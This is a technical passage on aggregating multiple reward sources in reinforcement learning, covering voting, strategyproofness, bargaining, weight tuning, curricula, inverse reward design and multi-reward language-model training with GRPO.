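To fit the model, the agent follows a policy for a fixed number of steps, called an epoch, and records the average reward from each source. After many epochs with different policies, it uses least squares to fit aₛ, bₛ, βₛ and pₛ to these averages. If Ben doubles all his rewards, aₛ and bₛ double but βₛ and pₛ stay the same. Only βₛ and pₛ affect the votes, so doubling doesn't change Ben's influence on them. Squaring the rewards can still change the fit, since the model is only linear in the divergence.

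The agent then finds each source's best response, the votes that maximise that source's estimated return if the other sources' votes stay fixed. For given efforts, it calculates the vote that would bring the average to pₛ, replaces any negative entries with zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. It then shifts the source's effort slightly towards the observations where this raises the estimated return, and repeats both steps until the votes settle.

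Finally, the agent looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of votes in which every source's vote is a best response to the others. It starts with every source voting for its preferred policy, then repeatedly replaces all the votes at once with best responses. If the changes start to grow, it moves only halfway to the new votes. In the example with films and news, the first average is 75 per cent films. Ben's vote then changes to (0, 1), the average becomes 50 per cent, and neither source can do better by changing its vote. If Ana leaves, the agent repeats the calculation with Ben alone and gets an even split, without any new learning.

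### The two experiments

The first experiment extended the earlier delivery task from one customer to three, each of whom gave 1 point per delivery. At the central junction, the agent chose between the loading point and the three customers, still without sensing whether it was carrying cargo. Training lasted 300 epochs of 200 steps. In each epoch, the agent followed a random policy with a probability that fell from 0.5 to 0.1.

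The algorithm learned that each customer wanted the agent to split its trips evenly between the loading point and that customer. At equilibrium the votes leaned heavily towards deliveries, and the agent chose all four places about equally often. When Shelton removed one customer, the policy adapted without further learning. If the two remaining customers each want an exactly even split, the agent at equilibrium goes to the loading point and to each customer a third of the time.

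This policy is inefficient even though the votes are equal. With four equal choices, each customer receives a delivery on one in 16 of the agent's trips from the junction. If the agent instead loaded on half its trips and visited each customer on a sixth of them, each would receive a delivery on one trip in 12, a third more. But loading benefits all three customers, so each does better by leaving the others to vote for it, and a Nash equilibrium doesn't prevent this free-riding.

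The second experiment used 15 states that form two loops sharing a central state, state 5. From there the agent can go left through a one-way door at state 1 or right through one at state 9, and it must then travel round the loop to state 5 before it can use a door again. One source rewards entering state 1 and the other rewards entering state 9. Moves go in the wrong direction one time in ten. Training lasted 1,000 epochs of 100 steps, and the probability of a random policy fell from 0.5 to 0.015.

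Both sources put most of their effort into state 5, where they had strong but conflicting preferences. They put little into the other states, where only one source had a strong preference or both preferred the same action. The agent therefore chose a direction at random in state 5 and then went quickly round the corresponding loop.

Adding up the rewards does not produce this behaviour, because circling the left loop forever is optimal for the sum and the agent has no reason to use the right one. Averaging the two sources' ideal policies does not work either, because in states 2 to 8 one policy goes left and the other goes right. The agent would therefore choose at random in all seven states. From state 5, it would take 16 steps on average to reach a door, compared with four by the direct route if no move failed.

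Shelton acknowledges that the model of returns needs the most improvement, because it allows each source only one preferred policy. If the delivery agent had one bit of memory, it could use 1 to mean "carrying cargo" and 0 to mean "empty", or the reverse. Both policies would work perfectly, but a policy halfway between them would not. The model can't represent returns with two separate peaks.

The method may also need more feedback than people will give. The two experiments ran for 60,000 and 100,000 steps, and every source gave a reward at each step. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues trained a software agent on rewards from real users of the online community LambdaMOO. In five months, 254 users gave it 3,171 rewards and punishments, about 12 each.

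### Whether honesty pays

Shelton concludes that no source could do better by lying about its reward function, because the algorithm already gives each source its best votes. This does not follow, because a Nash equilibrium only ensures that no source gains by changing its own votes while the other sources' votes stay fixed. If Ana reports different rewards, the algorithm recalculates Ben's votes as well as hers.

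Suppose Ana cares only about the evening and wants films. Ben cares equally about the morning and the evening and wants news at both times. If both are honest, all of Ana's effort goes into the evening. Ben needs only a tiny effort to win the morning because nobody opposes him there, so almost all of his effort also goes into the evening. The system shows films on half the evenings.

Now suppose Ana's rewards imply that a tenth of her concern is having films in the morning. At the new equilibrium, Ana's effort is 0.85 in the evening and 0.15 in the morning, while Ben's is 0.65 and 0.35, because he now has to compete for the morning. The share of films in the evening rises to 57 per cent. Ana gains from the lie, and Ben loses at both times of day.

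Other methods have the same weakness. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two people train a system by comparing its outputs. Output A is worth ½ to each person, while output B is worth ¾ to the first and nothing to the second. A system that maximises the total therefore produces A. But if the first person pretends to dislike the feature of A that the second person values, the first person's reported value for A falls to 0. The totals are then ½ for A and ¾ for B, so the system produces B and the first person gains ¼. A similar lie works against a rule that maximises the smallest return.

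Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any method that never rewards such lies can achieve only 1/k of the best possible total in the worst case, where k is the number of people. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which a voting rule that can select at least three options and never lets anyone gain by misreporting must always follow one particular voter. Suppose four people have different favourites, each worth 1 to one person and almost nothing to the rest, and all four share a second choice worth 0.99 to each of them. Following one person gives a total of about 1, while the shared choice gives 3.96.

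They avoid this limit by assuming that the policy can set each feature of its behaviour independently. Their algorithm estimates the weight each person puts on each feature and takes the median. If three people's weights on a feature are −2, 1 and 3, the median is 1. It stays at 1 if the third person claims a weight of 300, whereas the average would jump from 0.67 to 99.67. People can still gain slightly by lying because the estimates contain errors, but the possible gain shrinks as each person provides more comparisons. The assumption is realistic for volume and subtitles, which a system can adjust separately. It is less realistic for the choice of programme, since there may be no short comedy without violence.

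### Rescaling and ranking

Another approach is to put each source's values on the same scale before adding them. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) studies an agent that is unsure which ethical theory is right. One theory might require maximising well-being and another might forbid causing harm, with no common unit for comparing the two.

They first tried a scheme much like Shelton's, in which every theory has an equal budget of votes to use during a run. The learned votes were tactical. A theory with a slight preference for one action might use its whole budget on it, so an action that was every theory's second choice could never win. A theory also had no reason to use fewer votes when little was at stake. The votes often failed to converge.

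Their alternative, variance voting, calculates each source's votes from its Q-values. It subtracts the average Q-value of the available actions and divides by a standard deviation, which measures how much the source's Q-values differ between actions. The table shows this calculation for a single choice of programme, where Ben uses numbers 100 times larger than Ana's.

| Programme | Ana | Ben | Plain sum | Sum after rescaling |
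|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | 10 | 0 | 10 | −0.46 |
| Comedy | 8 | 800 | 808 | 0.93 |
| News | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | −0.46 |

The plain sum selects Ben's favourite, while the rescaled sum selects the comedy, which both residents like. With many states, the standard deviation reflects typical differences across all of them, so a source has more influence in states where its values differ more between options. Once the deviations stabilise, the method is a weighted sum with the usual limits. Adding a programme that nobody chooses can also change the deviations and therefore the result. Ecoffet and Lehman found variance voting more vulnerable to this than the earlier scheme.

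Alamdari and colleagues use ranks instead of reward amounts. They score a policy for each person by the fraction of all possible policies that the person likes less. Counting policies one by one would be impractical, so they represent each policy as a point, given by how often the agent takes each action in each state, and measure volumes in that space. The Borda rule chooses the policy with the highest total score, while the max-quantile rule chooses the policy whose lowest score is as high as possible. There is always a policy that each person prefers to at least 37 per cent of the alternatives.

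They tested these rules on an agent that can inspect one of five warehouses at a time to prevent accidents. In one version, each of five people cared about a different warehouse, and their penalties for accidents had different scales. The researchers put each person's return on a scale from worst possible to best possible, then used the Gini index to measure how unequal the outcomes were, with 0 meaning perfect equality.

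| Rule | Gini index |
|---|---|
| Highest total return | 0.44 |
| Highest minimum return | 0.29 |
| Borda | 0.02 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 |

Maximising the total reward almost ignored one person, and maximising the minimum reward was also unfair, because both methods compare people's raw rewards. The ranking rules need much more information, including every person's reward function and a model of the environment. The researchers sampled 500,000 random policies to estimate the scores.

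### Comparisons between outcomes

Asking people which of two outcomes they prefer avoids the need for numbers. A common method then fits a single reward function to everyone's answers, assuming that the larger the difference in reward between two outcomes, the more likely people are to prefer the one with the higher reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is an implicit form of voting. With enough data and a separate reward for each outcome, the fitted rewards rank outcomes by Borda score, which is the probability that a random person prefers an outcome to a random alternative.

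Suppose each option's score is the average share of people who prefer it to each alternative. If 60 per cent of people prefer a documentary to a thriller, the documentary wins. Suppose the designer then adds a slightly worse thriller, which everyone ranks just below the first. The documentary still scores 0.6, because 60 per cent of people prefer it to each thriller. But the first thriller now wins with 0.7, because 40 per cent prefer it to the documentary and everyone prefers it to the second thriller. The result depends on how many similar options the designer includes.

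*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) constructs training objectives that correspond to other voting rules, so the designer can choose the rule deliberately. Halpern and colleagues also describe maximal lotteries, which choose an outcome at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery would win a majority against them on average. In the example, the documentary beats both thrillers, so the lottery always selects it. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by equal margins, the lottery selects each a third of the time.

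Comparisons avoid the need for a common scale, but they don't show how strongly people prefer one outcome to another. If half of a group prefers one outcome and half prefers the other, the members may be nearly indifferent or may have strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person can't distinguish these cases, but two per person can be enough under certain conditions.

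### Bargaining

Bargaining theory keeps the amounts but measures each person's gain over a fallback, the outcome if they fail to agree. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of these gains. If Ben doubles all his numbers, every product doubles and the ranking stays the same. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) compares this with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives everyone the same fraction of their largest possible gain, and describes choosing between them as a choice of axioms rather than of optimiser. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) learns a separate reward function for each group of people and lets the designer choose how to combine the groups' returns, including by taking their product.

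The designer also has to set the fallback, which affects the result. Suppose Ana and Ben share four hours of television and value every hour equally. If neither gets anything without an agreement, the Nash solution gives them two hours each. If Ana could watch for one hour on a tablet without an agreement, the solution maximises (x − 1)(4 − x), where x is Ana's share, and gives her 2.5 hours. Ben also gets less if each extra hour matters less to him than the one before. If he values his share by its square root and neither has a fallback, Ana gets two thirds of the time.

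Doubling all of one party's costs doesn't change the outcome of either bargaining solution, but squaring them can. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that can be pictured as two people choosing a volume x between 0 and 1. Ana wants 0 and reports a cost of x², Ben wants 1 and reports (x − 1)², and each has a cost of 1 if they fail to agree. Both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions set the volume to 0.5. If Ana reports x⁴, which ranks all volumes in the same order, the Nash solution moves to 0.60 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to 0.62. If she instead reports x, the Nash solution moves to 0.42, closer to what she wants.

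Gupta and colleagues propose a method that needs only each person's favourite setting and the direction in which they would like to move from the current one. At each step, everyone pulls the setting in their preferred direction with a strength equal to its distance from their favourite. For the volume dial, the pulls balance at 0.5 whether Ana reports x, x² or x⁴. But the designer still has to choose a scale for the setting, because the distances depend on it. The midpoint of a dial marked in decibels is a different loudness from the midpoint of one marked in units of sound power.

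## Choosing weights and thresholds

Votes can replace weights when the rewards come from different people. A designer who writes all the rewards still has to decide how much of one sub-goal to give up for another. The decision involves different things depending on how the sub-goals relate.

### What each form leaves to the designer

| Form | Trade-off parameters |
|---|---|
| Conjunctive | The discount or deadline, and any bonus for achieving only some of the sub-goals |
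| Consecutive | The discount or deadline, and any reward for finishing the early stages |
| Simultaneous | A weight for each return, or a utility function and whether to apply it before or after averaging |
| Conditional: trigger | The level that switches the sub-goal on, and the size of its reward |
| Conditional: constraint | The limit, and whether it applies to each run or to the average |
| Conditional: priority | The order of the sub-goals, and a threshold or slack for each one except the last |

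Each run of a conjunctive or consecutive task either succeeds or fails, but the discount factor γ still determines how the agent trades speed against reliability. Suppose one plan completes the hospital robot's task in 10 steps with probability 0.9, and another completes it in 20 steps with probability 0.99. With γ at 0.99, the quick plan is worth 0.814 and the reliable one 0.810. With γ at 0.995, they are worth 0.856 and 0.896, so the robot switches to the reliable plan. A deadline of 15 steps would rule out the reliable plan.

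If an algorithm adjusts a penalty automatically, the designer does not have to guess the penalty's size, but someone still has to set the limit that the algorithm enforces.

### Why a weight has no meaning by itself

If the robot loses 1 point per second of travel and 3 points per jolt, it should accept a delay of up to three seconds to avoid a jolt. If a programmer then measures travel time in minutes instead of seconds but leaves the weights at 1 and 3, the robot should accept a delay of up to three minutes.

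How often a reward arrives matters as much as its units. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for a delivery and loses 0.01 points for every control step on which it vibrates. On a trip with 20 seconds of rough floor, it loses 2 points at 10 control steps a second, but 10 points at 50 steps a second, which cancels the reward for the delivery. The delivery reward is 1,000 times the vibration penalty in both cases, so the designer learns very little from comparing the two numbers.

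A weight is easier to judge as an exchange rate between outcomes, such as seconds per jolt. Even then, changing the rate may not change the robot's behaviour, as with the fast and gentle policies.

### Moving a weight in the market-maker

Chan and Shelton measured the effect of a weight in their simulated market. The security has a true price that jumps up or down at random. Informed traders know this price and trade when the market-maker's quotes are wrong, while uninformed traders buy and sell at random. The market-maker can't see the true price and observes only whether buyers or sellers are more numerous and the width of its own spread, which ranges from 1 to 4 units. On each step it can raise, lower or keep its buying price and its selling price. A wider spread earns it more per trade but gives traders a worse market.

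Chan and Shelton's reward for each step combines the change in profit with the current spread. They kept the weight on profit fixed and varied the weight on the spread from 0 to 0.3. Their printed formula adds the spread term, but a higher weight led to a narrower spread, so the term evidently worked as a penalty.

The average spread fell as its weight rose, and was about 2.7 in a typical run with a weight of 0.1. Profit fell as the spread narrowed, and the market-maker broke even at a spread between 2.8 and 2.9. A weight of 0.1 therefore implies an average loss, which nobody could have predicted from the weight alone.

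The choice of weights also depends on how often each quantity is counted. The changes in profit add up to the profit for the whole day, whereas the spread is counted again on each of the day's 250 steps. If profit has a weight of 1 and the spread has a weight of 0.1, one extra unit of spread throughout the day reduces the total reward as much as losing 25 units of daily profit. Dividing the same day into 500 steps would double that reduction.

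The learning method affected how precisely the weight controlled the outcome. Chan and Shelton compared SARSA, which produced deterministic policies, with an actor-critic method, which adjusts action probabilities in small steps and can settle on a random policy. Under both methods, the spread narrowed as the weight increased, but the spread varied much less under the random policies. A random policy can also achieve intermediate results. For example, one that holds spreads of 1 and 2 equally often averages 1.5.

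A further experiment replaced the weights with a target. The market-maker lost points according to how far each step's profit was from zero, in either direction. Its average spread settled at 2.83, and its daily profit had a mean of −0.48 and a median of 2. A designer who wants the market-maker to break even can therefore set that target directly instead of searching for a weight that achieves it, but no longer controls the spread.

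### Adjusting the weights and retraining

Most designers train an agent, watch what it does, change a weight and train it again. Each round can take a lot of time and compute. The total return doesn't show which reward caused a problem, and the cause may be something other than a weight.

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) makes the search for weights better informed by using the corrected form of modular learning. Each component of the reward has its own Q-value, Qᵢ, which evaluates the policy the agent actually follows. The agent chooses actions using Q, the sum of these values weighted by wᵢ. The paper's algorithm, SAC-D, applies this to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method for continuous actions that also gives the agent a bonus for keeping its policy random. SAC-D treats this bonus as another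 reward component.

Predicting many values is harder than predicting one, and a simple version of the method performed significantly worse than SAC over eight standard environments. SAC trains two networks and uses the lower of their estimates, because learned Q-values tend to be too high. Part of the problem was that the simple version took the lower estimate for each component separately, which made the total too low. If one network predicts 5 and 1 for two components and the other predicts 2 and 5, this gives 2 and 1, a total of 3, although the networks' own totals are 6 and 7. SAC-D instead takes both estimates from the network with the lower total, which gives 6. MacGlashan and colleagues also added a method that reconciles conflicting updates from different components. With both changes, the algorithm did slightly better than SAC overall, though its scores varied more.

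The separate values make it possible to measure how much each reward affects the agent's choices. The influence of component i compares the direction in which the agent would adjust its action with and without that component:

Iᵢ = λ‖∇ₐQ − ∇ₐ(Q − wᵢQᵢ)‖ = λ|wᵢ|‖∇ₐQᵢ‖

Here ∇ₐ is the gradient with respect to the action, which measures how steeply a value changes as the action changes, and λ is a step size. Dividing each influence by the sum of all the influences gives its share of the total. Suppose that driving slightly faster raises the robot's weighted value for deliveries at a rate of 3, lowers its weighted value for smoothness at a rate of 1, and leaves its weighted value for battery life unchanged at 50. Deliveries then have 75 per cent of the influence on speed and smoothness has 25 per cent. Battery life has none, even if its value is the largest of the three.

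MacGlashan and colleagues used this measure on Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land on a pad without wasting fuel. The task rewards landing and penalizes crashing, with extra rewards for approaching the pad, slowing down and staying upright. These extra rewards had a large influence throughout training, which suggests that the agent may have relied on them too heavily. Several other components never had much influence, so a designer could consider removing them or raising their weights.

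The separate predictions also revealed a fault that changing the weights would not fix. The agent's forecast of the landing reward stayed flat after touchdown, although the reward was getting closer. The simulator waits many steps before it gives this reward, and the agent's observations don't change during the wait. Adding a timer to the observations markedly improved the forecasts.

In a harder task, a two-legged robot had to walk over obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling outweighed the reward for moving forward, and the robot learned to stand still. When the weight on the falling penalty started at 0.01 and rose to 1 during training, the robot made much more progress in the first 200,000 updates, although SAC-D eventually found good policies without this gradual increase.

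These diagnostics describe the current policy. If the hospital robot averages two jolts per trip, the designer can calculate how a heavier penalty would change the score of its present route, but not which route it will take after retraining. The designer also has to decide whether a reward source's large influence is a fault, since a penalty for hitting patients ought to dominate when a patient is in the way.

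### Learning the best policy for every weight

Another approach is to choose the weights after training. *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) illustrates this with a guinea pig that can reach one of four stores of food in a maze. The stores contain the following amounts of hay and carrot, and w is the weight on hay.

| Store | Hay | Carrot | Weighted reward | Best when |
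|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w | w is above 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 − w | w is below 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | w is from 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.3w | Never |

Three policies therefore cover every preference that a weighted sum can express. Store 4 is on the Pareto front, but no weights select it, just as none selected the policy that split its time between two wards.

Convex hull value iteration finds such a list for a whole MDP. It updates the set of return vectors for each state and action with

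Q(s, a) = E[r + γ hull(∪ Q(s′, a′))]

The union collects the vectors for all actions a′ in the next state s′, and "hull" discards those that no weights would select. With γ = 0.9, an action that leads to the junction in the maze has the set (0.9, 0), (0, 0.9) and (0.54, 0.54). If an action leads to either of two such junctions at random, the algorithm averages each vector from one with each vector from the other, then discards the averages that no weights would select. For any fixed weights, the procedure gives the same values as ordinary value iteration.

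Barrett and Narayanan tested it on a grid where an agent fetches two resources and may cross two enemy squares. Each crossing carries a 10 per cent risk of an attack, in which the agent receives a penalty and loses everything it is carrying. The algorithm found six optimal policies. Two fetch both resources, one crossing both enemy squares and the other avoiding the first. Three fetch only the first resource, crossing an enemy square twice, once or never. The last fetches only the second resource and avoids both enemies.

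A person can compare descriptions of six behaviours more easily than three abstract weights, and can change their choice later without retraining. But Ropke points out that such trade-offs rarely have a single right answer, and listing the behaviours doesn't identify one.

Computation time rises steeply with the number of rewards. If each set contains n vectors and there are d rewards, an update can take about nᵈ times as long as an ordinary one when d is even. With ten vectors, it can take about 10,000 times as long for four rewards and 100 million times as long for eight. Barrett and Narayanan suggest that five or fewer rewards should be manageable. In the worst case, every deterministic policy is optimal for some weights, so the list of optimal policies becomes too long to use.

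The same sets can help find the weights. If a guinea pig always chooses the best store for its tastes and it goes to store 3, its weight on hay must be between 0.4 and 0.6. Its choices in other mazes would narrow the range.

### Agents that take the weights as an input

A neural network can replace the explicit list. A preference-conditioned agent receives the weights as an input alongside the state, trains on many settings of them, and changes its behaviour when the user changes the weights. It has to train partly on weights the user may never choose.

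*Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) avoids this by varying the weights only during learning. The agent always acts on the designer's best guess at the weights, and it stores the separate rewards from each step. When it later learns from a stored step, it uses the designer's weights about half the time. Otherwise, it multiplies each weight by a random factor between 0.25 and 4 and recalculates the reward.

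Suppose a step earns the hospital robot 2 points for speed and −1 for a jolt. The total reward is 1 if both weights are 1, but −3 if the speed weight is 0.5 and the jolt weight is 4. The network receives the weights as an input, so it can distinguish the two cases and learn from both.

The extra rewards improved performance even on the original objective, by around 10 per cent across 23 control tasks. This gain came with a network of 2.5 million parameters, but a network of about 0.3 million was too small for the method to give any improvement.

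To test steering, the researchers changed a running cheetah's target speed, a hopper's target height and a humanoid's penalty for large actions, without further training. Their agent averaged 0.58 on these alternative objectives, compared with 0.26 for an ordinary agent. Its score was close to that of an agent that also trained on the alternatives and had three times as much experience.

Steering grew weaker as the requested objective moved away from the original. An agent that has always acted on one set of weights has little experience of the behavior that very different weights would reward. In a separate comparison on ten tasks, a preference-conditioned agent did slightly better on the alternative objectives and worse on the original. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on how confident the designer is in the initial weights. Someone also has to set the range of factors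 used during training and the final weights.

### Introducing the rewards in stages

The penalty for falling stopped the two-legged robot from exploring because it applied at full weight from the start of training, although that weight suited the finished policy. In such cases, the designer can keep the weight and introduce the reward later in training.

Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, split the reward into a part for completing the task and a part for doing it well:

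r = r_task + w × r_style

The second part might penalise large movements or departures from a planned path. Freitag and colleagues call these terms constraints, but they are weighted penalties without a limit. If they apply from the start, an agent can learn to stand still, which avoids most of the penalties.

Their method trains the agent on r_task alone, then switches to the full reward. The agent stores both rewards for every step, so it can reuse its early experience after the switch. The method switches once the policy network's loss has stayed below a set threshold for 20,000 steps. This loss falls as the agent's predicted return rises.

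They tested this on 15 simulated control tasks with a penalty for large actions, using two standard algorithms, SAC and TD3. The table shows a selection of the scores, averaged over four runs with w = 1. Each task gives up to 1 point per step for at most 1,000 steps, before subtracting the penalty.

| Task | TD3 | TD3 in stages | SAC | SAC in stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spin an object with a finger | −80 | 561 | −118 | 630 |
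| Run on two legs | −61 | 202 | −103 | 196 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 867 | 439 | 407 | 853 |
| Turn an object with a finger (easy version) | −732 | −579 | 293 | 11 |

Stages clearly helped in the first two tasks. Without them, both algorithms failed to learn to spin the object and ended up with little more than the penalties. In the ball-and-cup task, one algorithm had a higher average with stages and the other had a higher average without them. Both of the lower averages had standard deviations of more than 750, and with only four runs, one or two complete failures could explain the difference.

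Most of the benefit came from what the agent had already learned. In three tasks where stages helped, resetting the networks at the switch greatly reduced performance, while deleting the stored experience made little difference.

A second test used a mobile robot that had to reach a goal while following a planned path, holding a set speed and moving smoothly. Training in stages improved its success rate, especially when the path, speed and smoothness requirements had large weights. The researchers scored every policy with w at 0.1, but training in stages with w at 0.2 produced the highest scores. The best weight for training may therefore differ from the one that expresses the designer's preference.

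Training in stages also requires the designer to decide which rewards come first and when to switch. In the mobile robot task, the success rate fell when the first stage included any of the style terms. The switching threshold depends on the scale of the rewards, so Freitag and colleagues set it to −50 for the control tasks and to −6 or −20 for the mobile robot. In some runs the agent never reached the threshold. They also cite Pathare and colleagues, who found a three-stage curriculum largely ineffective for autonomous trucks.

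### Inferring one reward from several attempts

A designer may find it easier to write a reward that works in one place than one that works everywhere. Suppose a detour on floor A adds 12 seconds and avoids four jolts, while a detour on floor B adds 20 seconds and avoids five. If the hospital robot should take the detour only on floor A, the penalty for one jolt must be greater than the penalty for three seconds of travel and less than the penalty for four. A designer who tunes a single jolt penalty for both floors has to find this narrow range by trial and error.

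*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) proposes that the designer write a separate reward for each environment. In this example, the designer could set the penalty to ten seconds on floor A and one second on floor B, and each would produce the right behaviour on its own floor. Averaging them gives 5.5 seconds, which is wrong for floor B. Independent reward design, the paper's method, instead treats each reward as evidence about a common one.

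The inference rests on an assumption from earlier work on inverse reward design, which Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, write as

P(r̃ | r*) ∝ exp(return under r* of the behaviour that r̃ produces)

where r̃ is the reward that the designer wrote and r* is the true one. The designer is more likely to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment used for testing. If one reward's behaviour is worth 2 points more than another's, the designer is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to write it. Multiplying these probabilities for the two floors, along with any prior belief about r*, favours penalties between three and four seconds, because only those make both behaviours optimal.

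In user studies on grid worlds and on motion planning for a seven-joint robot arm, Ratner and colleagues compared this with the usual process. People who wrote separate rewards worked faster, found the process easier and produced better results. The advantage was greatest when the separate problems were simpler than the joint one. The designer still has to recognise good behaviour in each environment and choose environments that reveal the important trade-offs. If neither floor had a rough surface, the two rewards would carry no information about jolts.

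### When the rewards conflict

Sometimes no single reward fits all the evidence. If the detour on floor B took only ten seconds, the direct route would be the better choice there only with a penalty below two seconds, but floor A would still require a penalty above three. At least one assumption must then be wrong. Perhaps the designer made a mistake, or cares about something the rewards leave out.

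Multiplying probabilities can give absurd results in such cases. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe Alice, who says that she wants avocado toast but usually chooses cake. Suppose her statement has a probability of 0.98 if she prefers toast and 0.01 if she prefers cake, and these values are swapped for her choice. If she prefers soup, suppose both have a probability of 0.2. The products are 0.0098 for toast, 0.0098 for cake and 0.04 for soup. If all three preferences were equally likely beforehand, soup then has a probability of 67 per cent, although she neither asked for it nor chose it.

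Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore look for a broader range of possible rewards that is still informative. In their example, an assistant books a flight for Alice. Her request for the shortest one suggests weights of 1 on dollars and 9 on hours, but her past choices suggest 9 on dollars and 1 on hours. The table gives the weighted cost of each flight, so lower is better.

| Weights (dollars, hours) | $1, 9 hours | $2, 5 hours | $6, 2 hours | $9, 1 hour |
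|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 1 | **18** | 23 | 56 | 82 |
| 5, 5 | 50 | **35** | 40 | 50 |
| 4, 6 | 58 | 38 | **36** | 42 |
| 1, 9 | 82 | 47 | 24 | **18** |

Averaging the two sets of weights gives 5 and 5, so the assistant would book the $2 flight without detecting any doubt. Allowing for an error in either number adds the pairs (1, 1) and (9, 9), which also select the $2 flight. The assistant must also consider intermediate trade-offs to detect that Alice might want the $6 flight, and can then ask her.

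Multitask Inverse Reward Design finds rewards that would explain behaviour in between what the two original rewards produce. If both rewards lead to the same behaviour, the result should preserve that behaviour. For example, a household robot whose two rewards both lead it to wash dishes with soap shouldn't need to ask about soap. This makes the method useful for acting, but less robust if both rewards share a mistake. In a toy environment, every method the researchers compared traded caution against information. They recommend the basic method when the agent must act on the result, and a variant when it matters more that the true reward remains among the possibilities.

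An agent that is still unsure of the reward should also avoid closing off options. Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose that it choose the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − λ × (expected loss of future reward compared with doing nothing)

where the expected loss is an average over the possible rewards and counts only decreases. The assistant can search for flights freely, since searching closes off nothing, but it should pause before it pays for a ticket that Alice can't return. How readily it pauses depends on λ, which the designer has to choose.

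## Several rewards in the training of language models

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it further by reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus the text the model has written so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and a run usually ends when the answer is complete. Several sources then score the answer. A program can check whether a calculation is right or whether code passes its tests. A reward model, a second neural network fitted to people's comparisons of answers, estimates how much people would like the answer. Simple rules can score its format and length, and a classifier can flag harmful content.

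### How the four forms appear

In the table, "correct", "format" and "short" are each 1 if the answer meets the requirement and 0 otherwise.

| Form | Example | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | The answer must be right and in the required format | correct × format |
| Consecutive | The model must find a source and then answer from it | Credit for the answer only if the search came first |
| Simultaneous | The answer should be likeable and brief | w₁ × preference score + w₂ × short |
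| Conditional: trigger | Brevity counts only if the answer is right | correct + w × correct × short |
| Conditional: constraint | The model should be helpful, provided that harmful answers stay rare | Helpfulness score, with a limit on the average rate of harm |

When a model must search before it answers, the text so far usually shows whether it has searched, so the model doesn't need a separate reward machine to track this. The scorer must still check that the search came before the answer.

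The steps of a consecutive task all belong to one run, unlike the stages of training. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a common sequence of stages in which a model imitates example answers, then learns from preferences, then learns from rewards that a program can check. The developer sets this order, and the finished model doesn't repeat the stages when it answers a question. The last stage's reward also doesn't depend on whether the model still does what it learned earlier. If that reward covers only correctness, the model can lose the polite tone it learned from preferences.

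*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) combines rewards for writing code in several ways. A program earns 0.05 each for correct format, valid syntax and successful compilation, 0.25 for running without errors, and 0.60 for passing every test. It can earn up to 0.30 more for structural similarity to a reference solution, and up to 0.20 for speed, but the speed reward applies only if the program passes every test. The reward for passing is conjunctive, the reward for speed is conditional, and a weighted sum combines all the rewards.

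The partial credit creates the trade-off described earlier for conjunctive sub-goals. Ignoring structure and speed, a cautious program that runs but fails a test earns 0.40. An ambitious program that passes with probability p and otherwise crashes earns 0.15 + 0.85p on average. The ambitious program has the higher expected reward only if p is above about 0.29.

### Summed rewards in group-relative policy optimisation

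Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular training algorithm from 2024, judges each answer against other answers to the same prompt. The model writes a group of answers, and answer j, with total reward Rⱼ, gets the advantage

Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean of the group's totals) / (standard deviation of the group's totals)

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. The larger the advantage, the stronger the push.

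Suppose there are two goals worth 1 point each, and the model writes two answers. If their totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the distances from the mean and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same. The answer that meets both goals in the second case therefore gets no more credit than the answer that meets one goal in the first.

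The alternative is to normalise each reward within the group and then add the results. A reward that is the same for both answers contributes nothing.

| Totals | Advantages if rewards are summed first | Advantages if rewards are normalised first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |

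Meeting both goals now earns twice as much credit as meeting one. This is still a sum, so it doesn't express "and".

Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify trivial differences. Suppose four answers are all wrong, and one of them earns 0.01 points for style. Its advantage is 1.5 and the others get −0.5, the same as if it had earned a full point for being the only correct answer. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves that this amplification occurs when every answer in a group fails. In its experiments on long tasks where agents seldom succeed, the division alone determined whether training was catastrophic or benign. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by a small standard deviation also amplifies noise in the updates.

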